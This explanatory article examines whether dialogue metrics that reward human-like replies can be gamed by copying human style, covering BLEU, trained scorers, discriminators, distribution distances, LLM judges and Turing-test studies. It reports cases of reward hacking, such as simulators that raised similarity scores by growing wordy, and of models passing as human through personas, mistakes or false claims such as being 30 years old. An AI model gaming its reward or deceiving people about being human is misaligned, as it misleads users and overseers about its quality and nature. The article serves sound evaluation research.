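# Can a dialogue metric that rewards similarity to human conversation be gamed by imitating human style?

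## How dialogue systems are scored by their likeness to human conversation

A dialogue system is a program that takes part in a conversation. The term covers assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks, companion bots, and user simulators, which play the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant. To find out whether one version of a system converses better than another, developers often measure how closely each version's replies resemble human ones. A human-similarity metric is any score that rises as replies look more like those people give, whether the score comes from a formula, a trained model or a large language model (LLM) acting as judge.

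Scoring dialogue systems by their likeness to human conversation goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine does well if a questioner cannot tell it from a person. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) adopts the same premise, that a good dialogue model should produce utterances indistinguishable from human ones. This premise does not specify which similarities matter. People who chat online write short messages, drop capitals and make typos, and a program can copy all of these habits without following the conversation. A metric that rewards them can give a high score to a system that replies badly.

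### Why open conversation is hard to score

A system that books restaurant tables is easy to grade because the diner either gets a table or does not. Open conversation has no such test. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, attribute the difficulty to the one-to-many problem, in which the conversation so far allows more valid replies than anyone could write down in advance. The question "what do you want to do tonight?", for example, has many reasonable answers. Translation has a milder form of this problem. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that a sentence has a fairly small set of reasonable translations, so comparing a machine's version with one or two human versions works tolerably well.

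Researchers still check every automatic metric against human ratings of replies, but those ratings are slow, expensive and not very consistent. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) report in *Spot The Bot* that half of the conversations collected between people and bots in one chatbot competition were too poor to use. Mehri and colleagues note that the same rater may give different scores depending on mood. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of having crowdworkers evaluate chatbots and found that the best method depended on which systems were being compared. Developers also want a score after every change to the system, or for every single reply during training, and no panel of raters can supply that many.

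### Five kinds of metric

An invented exchange helps to compare the metrics. Someone messages a friend, "I put twice the salt in the soup. Can I save it?", and the friend writes back, "oh no lol, I do that all the time. just add water". Three systems receive the same message. The first gives a useful reply, "Sure, thin it with unsalted broth and taste as you go." The second gives a bland reply, "oh no lol, I do that all the time". The third gives a long reply, a paragraph that opens with regret, says oversalting is a common cooking mistake, lists dilution, potatoes and lemon juice as effective strategies, and offers a recipe.

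Surface style means the features of a reply that a reader could notice without understanding the context, such as length, casing, typos, slang and stock phrases. Substance means whether the reply fits the context, is correct and does what the conversation needs. The bland reply matches the friend's style but doesn't help with the soup, while the long reply would save the soup but sounds like a machine.

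Word-overlap metrics compare the system's reply with a reference, which is what a person wrote at that point in the conversation, and return a number between 0 and 1. The best known is BLEU, which came from machine translation. It calculates what proportion of the reply's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference, combines those proportions, and lowers the score if the reply is shorter than the reference. Every word of the bland reply occurs in the friend's message in the same order, so its BLEU score over single words and pairs is about 0.72, and only the penalty for shortness keeps it from 1. The useful reply shares no words with the friend's message and scores 0, though it would have scored higher if the friend had mentioned broth. The long reply shares a few scattered words and also scores at or near 0.

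Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared such metrics with human ratings. They asked 25 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate replies were to 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each context had five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere, three picked or written by dialogue systems, and one written by a human annotator. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 means that the metric and the raters ranked the replies in the same order and 0 means no relation. BLEU over single words and word pairs reached 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu, while two random halves of the raters agreed with each other at about 0.95. Metrics that compare word meanings instead of exact words did no better than BLEU. When the reply and the reference differed in length by six words or more,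 single-word BLEU scores fell from 0.17 to 0.10, but the human ratings barely changed. A hundred replies per source is a small sample, but Lowe and colleagues later scored 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations and found an even weaker relation, 0.04 for the same version of BLEU that had reached 0.36.

Trained scorers replace the formula with a model that learns from examples. ADEM, built by Lowe and colleagues, takes in the context, a reference and the reply, and predicts the rating a person would give on a scale from 1 to 5. On replies it had not seen in training, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.43, against 0.05 for BLEU, although *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that reversing the word order could distort them. Other scorers need no reference and learn from conversations themselves, for instance from which comments on Reddit drew votes and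 answers. Both kinds of scorer reflect the preferences in their training data. Raters tend to favour short replies, because a short reply is often generic enough to suit any context, and Lowe and colleagues had to rebalance their training data so that ADEM would not rely on length to predict ratings. A scorer that has learned to relate replies to their context should rate the useful reply highly. The bland reply should still get a respectable score, because it would suit almost any kitchen accident.

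A discriminator takes in a context and a reply and returns the probability that a human wrote the reply. It is trained on human and machine replies labelled by source. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) trained one to tell human email replies from those of Google's Smart Reply system, and it was right 62.5% of the time. It gave longer replies higher scores even when they were incoherent. When it ranked one-word answers to a question about a party, it put "Ya" above "Yes", and it never ranked "Thank you" near the top of a list. Smart Reply wrote short, polite, predictable messages, so anything longer or odder looked human by comparison. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a system able to fool the discriminator would also please people more. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a later study in which discriminators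 and human raters agreed very little.

A discriminator's scores therefore depend on how the machines in its training data sound. One trained on Smart Reply might well have scored the long reply about the soup highest. One trained on present-day assistants would probably rank the bland reply first and the long one last. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this dependence. Given two transcripts, one with a human respondent and one with an AI, the commercial detector GPTZero picked the human correctly 89% of the time overall, but only 59% when the AI was Eliza, a 1960s keyword-matching program that few modern readers would mistake for a person.

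Distribution distances compare a system's replies as a whole with a collection of human replies. In *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) use a language model to turn each pair of context and reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how far the system's vectors are from the human ones by comparing the centre and spread of the two sets. This gives one number per system, so none of the three soup replies has its own score. A system that sent the bland reply to everyone would do badly because human replies vary far more, but one that sent casual messages with a human amount of variety might do well. On six sets of rated dialogues, the better version of this metric ranked systems much as people did, with correlations from 0.80 to 1.00, though one of those sets contained only four systems.

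LLM judges are general-purpose language models that answer a question about a reply. The prompt contains the context, the reply, the question, and sometimes a reference. The output may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two replies, often with reasons. The judgment depends almost entirely on the question. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) gives two versions of one prompt, one asking whether the reply contains the same information as the reference and the other asking whether it "seems natural and human generated". On the first question, the useful and long replies have a fair chance and the bland reply should fail. On the second, the bland reply should pass and the long one should fail. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instead gives the judge a real person's reply and a model's, and has it rate from 1 to 7 which one the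 human wrote.

Strong judges can match human raters on well-defined questions. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a judge built on Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of five experts in 89% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 77% to 88%. Agreement also depends on the quality being rated. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) had people and a judge rate 360 conversations with coding agents, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 on naturalness but 0.51 on coherence, which requires understanding the whole exchange. *DRE* (2025) reports that judges have difficulty distinguishing between several plausible replies and that their scores change with the wording of the prompt.

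A persona can also fool judges. In the transcripts that Hager and colleagues used, some of the AI systems were told to act as an introverted, "chill" college student steeped in internet culture. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the human 96% of the time when the AI had no such persona and 59% when it did. Human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%, worse than guessing, while GPTZero's held steady. A persona changes what a system talks about as well as how it writes, so the drop reflects more than typos and slang. *HAL* (2026) uses transcripts from the same Turing-test study to find the cues that reveal whether a speaker is human, in order to make models sound more human.

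### How a score puts pressure on a system

A dialogue metric can do little harm until someone acts on its scores. In the mildest case, a developer scores a few systems and keeps the best, but even this can go wrong. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for automatic metrics built on models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters prompted to rate each conversation, did better on average than both competing teams. Its scores had a correlation of 0.38 with users' ratings of overall quality, and an average correlation of 0.17 across ten qualities. Every metric in the contest favoured the Mistral chatbot, which the human participants ranked significantly lower, so a developer who relied on these metrics would have leaned towards a system that people liked less.

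Best-of-n sampling optimizes more strongly for the metric's score. The system writes n replies to the same context, the metric scores them, and the user receives only the top one. If the candidates were the three soup replies, BLEU would rank the bland one first. The system itself does not change, but a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a reply the metric overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used n as high as 60,000.

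Training goes further because it changes the system. In reinforcement learning, the system writes replies, the metric's score serves as the reward, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Li and colleagues trained a dialogue model this way, using the discriminator's probability of "human" as the reward. In training on preference pairs, the system learns without a separate reward, directly from pairs of replies in which a person or a metric has marked the better one. The danger remains with this approach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline under heavy training with three such methods, in models from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

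### Goodhart's law

The score a developer measures is a proxy, and the quality it stands in for is the target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) follows the remark through Keith Hoskin's rewording to the version that Marilyn Strathern made popular: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (In that sentence "target" means the thing people aim at, which here is the proxy.)

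The mildest form of the law is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a reply's score equals its quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the quality to expect from a reply with a given score is then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If the two are equal, half of any gain in score is real and the other half is luck. Picking the top scorer disappoints, but it still helps. The law turns harmful under other conditions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when large errors are common enough compared with large differences in quality, the very highest scores go with lower quality, because a huge error is the likeliest way to reach them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes another route, in which optimisation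 pushes a system out of the range where proxy and target went together at all. Among real messages a relaxed tone may well accompany attention to the other person. That says little about a program that can produce the tone on demand.

Gaming means raising the proxy without raising the target, whether or not anyone intends it. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy past the point where the target stops rising or starts to fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also give a stricter definition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which requires the target to fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall when they used a large scoring model in place of people and trained smaller scorers on its outputs. As they optimised against a small scorer, the score from the large model rose and then fell.

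*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. An LLM judge set the reward by comparing each prediction with the person's real words for similar meaning and complete information. The reward rose steadily during training. Two annotators then compared the model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. They chose the model's reply 36.5% of the time before training and never after it was trained on the judge's score. The replies had grown wordy and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations, so the model had gamed the similarity score while sounding less like a person. A discriminator can also reward wordiness. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026),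 simulators trained against a fixed discriminator maximised its naturalness score within 75 steps by making their utterances much longer.

### What the likeness is for

Both of those cases concern user simulators, which are meant to sound human. In the soup exchange, a simulator would write the question, and a hurried "put 2x salt in soup help" might be a better simulation than a courteous paragraph. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure a simulator's human-likeness separately from whether the assistant completes the task. They warn that models told simply to act as a user tend to be wordy and too cooperative, which can distort any test of an assistant that relies on them. Their definition of human-likeness covers behaviour in context as well as vocabulary, so a simulator that gets the slang right but agrees to everything is still a poor stand-in for a customer.

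For an assistant, likeness to human conversation is at most a means to helping the user. Someone who has oversalted a soup wants to know how to fix it, and a natural tone helps only if it makes the advice easier to take. A bland reply such as "I oversalt soup all the time" doesn't help, and it is false when a program says it. Likeness matters more for a companion, because warmth and ease are much of what its users come for. A metric that rewards those qualities measures something real, but users would soon tire of a companion that answered every message with "oh no lol".

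## Deciding whether sounding human is the quality wanted

Anyone choosing a human-similarity metric has to decide first whether likeness to people is the target itself or a proxy for something else, such as useful advice. Developers who use it as a proxy rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with three premises:

1. People usually reply sensibly.
2. A reply that makes sense from a person also makes sense from a dialogue system.
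3. A high score shows that a system replies as people do.

If all three hold, a system with a high score usually replies sensibly. The argument is partly convincing, because human conversations are a cheap and plentiful record of mostly sensible replies, and a program that matched people in every respect, including how they answer questions, would converse well.

People usually reply sensibly, but they also make mistakes, bore one another and mislead. A system that matched them perfectly would copy those faults and know no more than they do. The friend who wrote "just add water" gave passable advice about the soup, but a metric that uses this reply as its standard gives no extra credit for suggesting broth. This limit hardly matters in small talk, but it matters a good deal for an assistant that people consult because it knows more than their friends.

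Some replies that would be ordinary chat from a person also stop making sense when a program sends them. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) gives examples from datasets in which users chose between two models' replies. When a user asked how old the models were, one answered that it was 30, and the user preferred the other, which explained that it was an AI without a physical form. Another model responded to a question about legalising cannabis by expressing nostalgia for Colorado.

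The premise about scores is the weakest, because a system can reply "as people do" in style alone. Recent Turing tests give some idea of how much style can help a system when people do the scoring.

### What persuades a human judge

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had an interrogator exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human, and after five minutes the interrogator decided which one was human. The 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers played 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator took it for the human, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

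The language models played under one of two prompts. A minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to pass as human, and supplied background such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% with the minimal prompt. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the persona and 38% with the minimal prompt. The 1960s program ELIZA won 23%, and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt won 21%. In a later run of longer, 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the persona still won 59%, and ELIZA won 17%.

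The persona prompt described what sort of person GPT-4.5 should sound like, and the win rate doubled without the model becoming any more capable. Jones and Bergen infer that these models can behave in ways that look human but cannot easily identify those ways on their own.

Interrogators also explained their choices. The most common kind of reason, at 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or more "humanly" language. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, for instance that a witness kept avoiding questions. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (*HAL* later turned transcripts of these games into a score made of sixteen traits.)

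Some of the reasons interrogators gave for judging a witness human would count against an assistant. One interrogator chose a witness for making an error, and some chose ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, since people often can't answer questions that a language model can. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. An assistant trained to win such games would learn to withhold answers it could give.

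Human judges respond to style, but that doesn't mean the winning model lacked substance. GPT-4.5 could answer questions under either prompt, and nobody graded its answers. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial habits can make a model lose but that models "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone", because the winner has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Some evidence supports this. Verdicts based on how a witness handled questions were among the most accurate, which suggests that evasive replies help judges identify a machine. But no witness in the study combined the persona's slang with replies that missed the point, so the study can't show whether style alone would be enough to win. ELIZA and GPT-4o also nearly tied, even though GPT-4o can write working code and ELIZA rearranges the user's sentences, so the win rate clearly does not rank systems by what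 they can do.

A win rate of 73% is also odd as a measure of likeness, because it means that interrogators chose the machine over the real person as the human in 73 of every 100 games, where a perfect match would give 50. Jones and Bergen explain the excess by noting that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and an AI. A machine can be closer to their idea of a human, and further from their idea of an AI, than most people are.

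Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a measure that counts such an excess as a mismatch:

indistinguishability = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

Here accuracy is the share of games in which the judge picks the real person. The formula gives 1 when judges do no better or worse than guessing, and 0 when they are always right or always wrong. On overall win rates, GPT-4.5 scores 0.72 with the minimal prompt and 0.54 with the persona. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate but, by this measure, made it less like the people it played against. LLaMa's score rose from 0.76 to 0.88 because the persona brought its win rate close to 50%.

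### Passing as one particular person

Interrogators who are strangers can rely only on general ideas of what people are like. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. A machine had to pass as the paper's lead author to friends who had known him for between 2 and 13 years. Their system gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the results of his personality test, notes on his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages. In 7 of 10 games, interrogators chose the system over a friend who was also imitating him. In 13 of 20 other games, they chose the author himself over the system. With so few games, neither result differs reliably from chance.

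The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. Of the seven interrogators who took the system for the author, five said they relied on writing style. Others found the style overdone, with too many emojis and the same "Yo bruh" opening three times. They also noticed missing reactions that no list of writing habits would supply. One had called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, though the real author would have pushed back. Another recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party, but the system was given the same exchange and did not follow it up. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model to stay on topic.

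*Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared strangers with acquaintances. Five strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real person's, whereas seven acquaintances chose the real person's replies most. The panels were tiny, but the pattern fits the interviews. Without the shared history that a friend can check a reply against, a stranger can judge only whether somebody might have written it. An LLM judge deciding whether a reply sounds human is in the same position.

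### Whether users want assistants to sound human

Passing as human is not an assistant's job, so the more useful evidence for assistants concerns what their users prefer. Cheng and colleagues measure human-like tone with a score called HumT. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said":

HumT = log [ (P(he said + text) + P(she said + text)) / P(it said + text) ]

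"Hello!" gets a positive score, and a string of computer code gets a negative one. Texts with many pronouns, especially "I", and warm words score high, while long analytical texts score low. Four annotators who knew the project labelled samples as human-like or not. Their labels agreed substantially with one another and matched the scores. The formula uses only the first 300 characters of the reply and none of the context, so a reply cannot lose points for being off topic, and the bland reply about the soup would probably score higher than the useful one.

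Cheng and colleagues then applied HumT to five datasets of compared replies. People had chosen the better reply in four, and an AI model had chosen it in the fifth. In every dataset the preferred replies were less human-like on average, by 1% to 4% on the ratio inside the logarithm. Greetings were an exception in the one dataset where they were examined separately, although that difference could be chance. The gaps were small, and the replies differed in more than tone. When a user asked how to make some code asynchronous, the human-sounding reply was "No problem, I can help you with that!" The preferred reply listed ways to do it, which may simply have been what the user wanted.

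A second experiment deliberately made the tone of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model less human-like. The method, DumT, trained the model on 500 preference pairs in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score. Annotators compared the new model's replies with the original's on 500 prompts. They preferred the new replies 40% of the time and the old ones 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging, while those who preferred the new version found it less wordy, and one of them objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry".

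The new model's score also rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on RewardBench, a benchmark built from pairs of better and worse answers. That gain is weaker evidence than it looks, since a control model trained on pairs picked without regard to tone reached 0.67. The benchmark is a test of substance, but it can also reward style. In one set of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that had only learned to avoid "I" would do well there. On the chat questions, where the approved answers sound more human, the new model did worse.

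Cheng and colleagues tuned a model in the opposite direction, to maximise HumT. It scored at most 0.51 on RewardBench, about the same as random guessing, and in some settings its tone was hardly more human than before.

### Automatic scores against users' impressions

Even developers who want a human-sounding system need a score that agrees with what users perceive. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study, built three chatbots on language models and compared an automatic score for anthropomorphism (the impression that a system is human) with participants' impressions. The two did not align well. But three chatbots are too few to reject the metric, because misranking one is enough to spoil the agreement.

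In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), automated scores did agree with the perceptions of 1,101 people, perhaps partly because the scores covered behaviour over several turns. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that users judging how human an AI seems pay more attention to conversation flow and perspective-taking than to abstract matters such as consciousness. A score for the tone of a single reply doesn't measure conversation flow or perspective-taking.

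### A rule for each use

To decide whether sounding human is the goal, a developer can imagine two replies to the same message, one more useful and one more human-sounding, and ask which the system should send.

For an assistant, the quality wanted is usefulness. The developer should score correctness and fit to the context directly, and separately check that tone falls within an acceptable range rather than trying to maximise a tone score. The range depends on the task. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, had office workers set sliders for traits such as formality, empathy and humour across seven applications, and found that they wanted relatively little personification in a coding assistant. The developer can still use a human-similarity metric to catch stilted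 replies, as long as a high score never makes up for a wrong answer.

The case for rewarding human-likeness is strongest for companion chatbots. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), how human a chatbot seemed was the best predictor of the social health benefits people reported, accounting for 26% of the variance. The study is correlational, so the benefits may instead lead people to see a companion as more human. A companion's score should include human-likeness, but users should judge it over whole conversations, and also judge whether the companion takes in what they tell it.

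For a user simulator, the human-sounding reply is better even when it is confused, ignorant or rude, because real users sometimes are. The developer should aim to match a particular population of users rather than make the simulator seem as human as possible. In a blind comparison with real users' messages, judges should pick the simulated message as the human one about 50% of the time, and a rate of 73% would suggest a caricature. The judges should also know the population well enough to notice what is missing from the simulated messages.

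## Working out what a metric can and cannot see

Every human-similarity metric reduces a conversation to features and compares those. The features might be the words a reply shares with a human one, its length, or a vector from a language model. Before running the metric, a developer can list its inputs and features, then look for a bad reply with the same features as a good one. HumT, for instance, ignores the context, so it gives "oh no, I'm so sorry" the same score whether the reply answers bad news or a wedding invitation.

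### The feature argument

Let P be the distribution of conversations in which people reply, meaning a probability for every pair of context and reply. Let Q be the distribution when the system replies to the same contexts. A function φ turns each pair into features, which gives a human distribution of features, P_φ, and the system's, Q_φ. Let D be a measure of difference such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Then

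D(P_φ ‖ Q_φ) ≤ D(P ‖ Q)

Transforming data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart, a result known as the data-processing inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains it, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for a family of divergences.

The inequality does not show what the features leave out. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, split the KL divergence into two parts:

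KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P_φ ‖ Q_φ) + KL between texts that share the same features

Neither part can be negative, and the metric calculates only the first. A score based on capitalization and slang, for example, would be the same for "oh no lol, just add water" and "oh no lol, just add salt". A system could reduce the first part to 0 without reducing the second.

Sampling error aside, a large gap in features therefore proves that the system differs from people, but a small gap doesn't prove that it resembles them. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) reaches the same conclusion about discriminators. A score from limited features is an optimistic bound on how closely a model resembles people, so it can show that a model is poor but not that it is good. Adding features can only tighten the bound.

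Reducing text to features need not lose much information. The 2012 paper on Rényi divergence also shows that sorting outcomes into finitely many bins can approximate the full divergence to any desired accuracy if the bins are fine enough. But finer bins require more data. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a metric that turns texts into vectors, groups the vectors into k clusters and compares how human and machine texts are spread over the clusters. With well-chosen clusters, the loss from grouping shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but the error from having only n samples grows roughly as √(k/n), so a developer with a few hundred conversations has to use coarse features.

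Features from a language model can also miss properties that nobody meant to exclude. Pimentel and Cotterell's team tested MAUVE-style clusters by comparing 2,500 human web texts with 2,500 others that they had altered. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the score, and the texts without articles scored better than fluent text from the language model GPT-2 XL. Cutting texts to a third of their length worsened the score more. Swapping the first halves of texts with one another also worsened it, so the clusters did reflect coherence to some extent. These features therefore miss some surface style and capture some substance, whereas a critic of human-similarity metrics might expect the reverse. Pimentel and colleagues still warn that a system could exploit what the clusters miss.

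### Fréchet BERT Distance

The distribution distance that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2021 makes a good worked example because its definition is short. Its better-known version, the Fréchet BERT Distance (FBD), takes its vector for each pair of context and reply, a list of 768 numbers, from the language model BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. It summarises all the human vectors by their average, μ_h, and their covariance matrix, Σ_h, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It does the same for the system's vectors and calculates

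FBD = ‖μ_h − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_h + Σ_s − 2(Σ_h Σ_s)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. (The 2021 paper prints the first term without the square. Chan, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation*, describe the distance as a squared one between fitted bell curves, which requires it.)

The language model first replaces each exchange with a vector, and FBD then keeps only the average and covariance of the vectors. The second step would lose no information if the vectors followed a bell curve exactly, but on a test of this assumption, where 1 means a perfect fit, RoBERTa's vectors averaged about 0.7 and BERT's about 0.6. The covariance estimates must also have been rough, because the matrix has almost 300,000 separate entries and each of the six sets of rated dialogues contained only 60 to 150 samples.

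The RoBERTa version still correlated closely with human ratings, but that depended heavily on the language model. Replacing RoBERTa with BERT lowered the rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.40 on one set and from 0.86 to 0.43 on another. On the one set with separate ratings for different qualities, the RoBERTa version had a correlation of 0.98 with relevance and 0.43 with grammar. This is only weak evidence that FBD measures substance, because even BLEU reached 0.86 with relevance on the same systems. Nobody had built those systems to raise an FBD score, so the good ones could be better in several ways at once. The correlations therefore don't show what would happen if a developer improved only the style.

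Suppose a system shuffles human replies so that they go to the wrong people. A metric that uses only the replies gives it a perfect score, because the collection of replies is the same. FBD also includes the context in each vector, so it can detect the mismatch if the vectors reflect how a reply relates to its context. But if each vector were the sum of a context part and a reply part, shuffling the replies would leave the average unchanged and alter only the covariance.

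### A toy case with one feature

The formula becomes simple when reply length is the only feature. Each average is then a single number, m, each spread is a standard deviation, s, and

distance = (m_h − m_s)² + (s_h − s_s)²

Suppose human replies average 10 words with a standard deviation of 5, and a helpful but wordy assistant averages 30 words with a standard deviation of 8. The distance is (10 − 30)² + (5 − 8)² = 409. If the assistant learns to match the human mean and standard deviation, the distance falls to 0, whether its replies still answer the question or are random words.

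Other odd systems also score well. One that sends everyone the same ten-word sentence has no variation in length, so it scores 25, far better than the helpful assistant. One that sends only five-word and fifteen-word replies, in equal numbers, has a mean length of 10 words and a standard deviation of 5. No group of people writes like that, but the system scores a perfect 0 because the formula compares only the mean and standard deviation.

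Real metrics use more statistics than this, but the same problem can arise. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, score user simulators on ten properties of their vocabulary, grammar and predictability:

alignment = 1 − average of |simulator's value / human value − 1|

A simulator that matches people on all ten statistics scores 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to act as a user, scored 0.64, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on real users' messages scored 0.86. Yet Gemini was better at criticising the assistant where real users had, with an F1 score of 79 against 74. F1 penalises both missed criticisms and false alarms, and its maximum here is 100. Gemini had also labelled which messages counted as criticism, which may have favoured it. Even so, the ten statistics are clearly a poor measure of when a user would object.

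Some recent work on simulators reports such properties separately. *MIMESIS* (2026) gives one score for communication style, including wordiness and politeness, and another for whether simulated users lead to the same pattern of task successes as real ones. In *ConvApparel* (2026), statistics such as turns per session and words per turn make up one of three parts of the evaluation.

### The optimal discriminator

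A discriminator learns its features from examples, so its definition does not reveal what they are. Theory does, however, describe the best discriminator anyone could have. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived it for a method that trains a discriminator against a generator, the network that produces the machine examples. For a context x and a reply y, its output is

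D*(x, y) = P(y | x) / (P(y | x) + Q(y | x))

where P(y | x) is the probability that a person gives that reply in that context, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the system does. The formula assumes equal numbers of human and machine replies. If a particular reply comes from people with weight a and from the system with weight b, the discriminator's average training score on it is a log D + b log(1 − D), which peaks at D = a/(a + b).

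Imitating human style would not be enough to game this discriminator. Suppose one person in a hundred would answer the message about the soup with "oh no lol, I do that all the time", and the system always does. The discriminator's output is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, so it gives a 99% probability that the reply came from the machine, even though it is something a person would write. To get an output of one half everywhere, the system would have to give every reply as often as people do in the same context, including the suggestion to add water. Even this ideal discriminator would penalise a system for suggesting broth more often than people do.

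The discriminator needs to see the context of each reply. Without it, even an unlimited discriminator could compare only how often each reply occurs overall, so it could not detect human replies sent to the wrong people.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang proved that the best discriminator needs just two numbers for each reply, its probability under the system and its probability among people. They calculated the first from the model and estimated the second by asking 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was. Their combined score, HUSE, is 1 when a classifier using both numbers does no better than guessing and 0 when it is always right. They tested a chit-chat model trained on Reddit comments, then lowered its temperature, which makes it keep more to its most probable words. A version of the score based on crowdworkers' ratings alone rose from 0.56 to 0.92, but HUSE fell from 0.56 to 0.49.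 Individual replies had become more typical, but the replies as a group had become too uniform. People who rate single replies can't notice that uniformity, which makes them a limited discriminator. The test used only 100 human and 100 machine sentences.

### Why a limited discriminator can pass a poor imitation

Real discriminators have a fixed number of parameters and a finite set of training examples. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked what follows when a generator defeats every discriminator of a given size. They defined the neural net distance, roughly the best separation any network of that size can achieve between two distributions, and showed that it can be near zero even when the distributions are very different.

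Their example is a generator that memorises real examples and repeats them. If the discriminator has p parameters, about p/ε² memorised examples are enough to bring the distance below ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Giving the discriminator more training examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size. In dialogue, such a generator would be a program that only repeats exchanges from a large stock of real ones. But for a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that stock would need about 100 million examples, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle rather than how a chatbot is likely to game the metric.

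The theorem is also about missing variety, not style without substance. The feature argument connects the two. A discriminator with limited size or training relies on whatever features separate its examples most easily. If length and casing already separate most human replies from most machine ones, learning whether a reply makes sense may improve its training performance very little. Access to the context doesn't prevent this. Kannan and Vinyals's email discriminator had the context and still favoured long replies.

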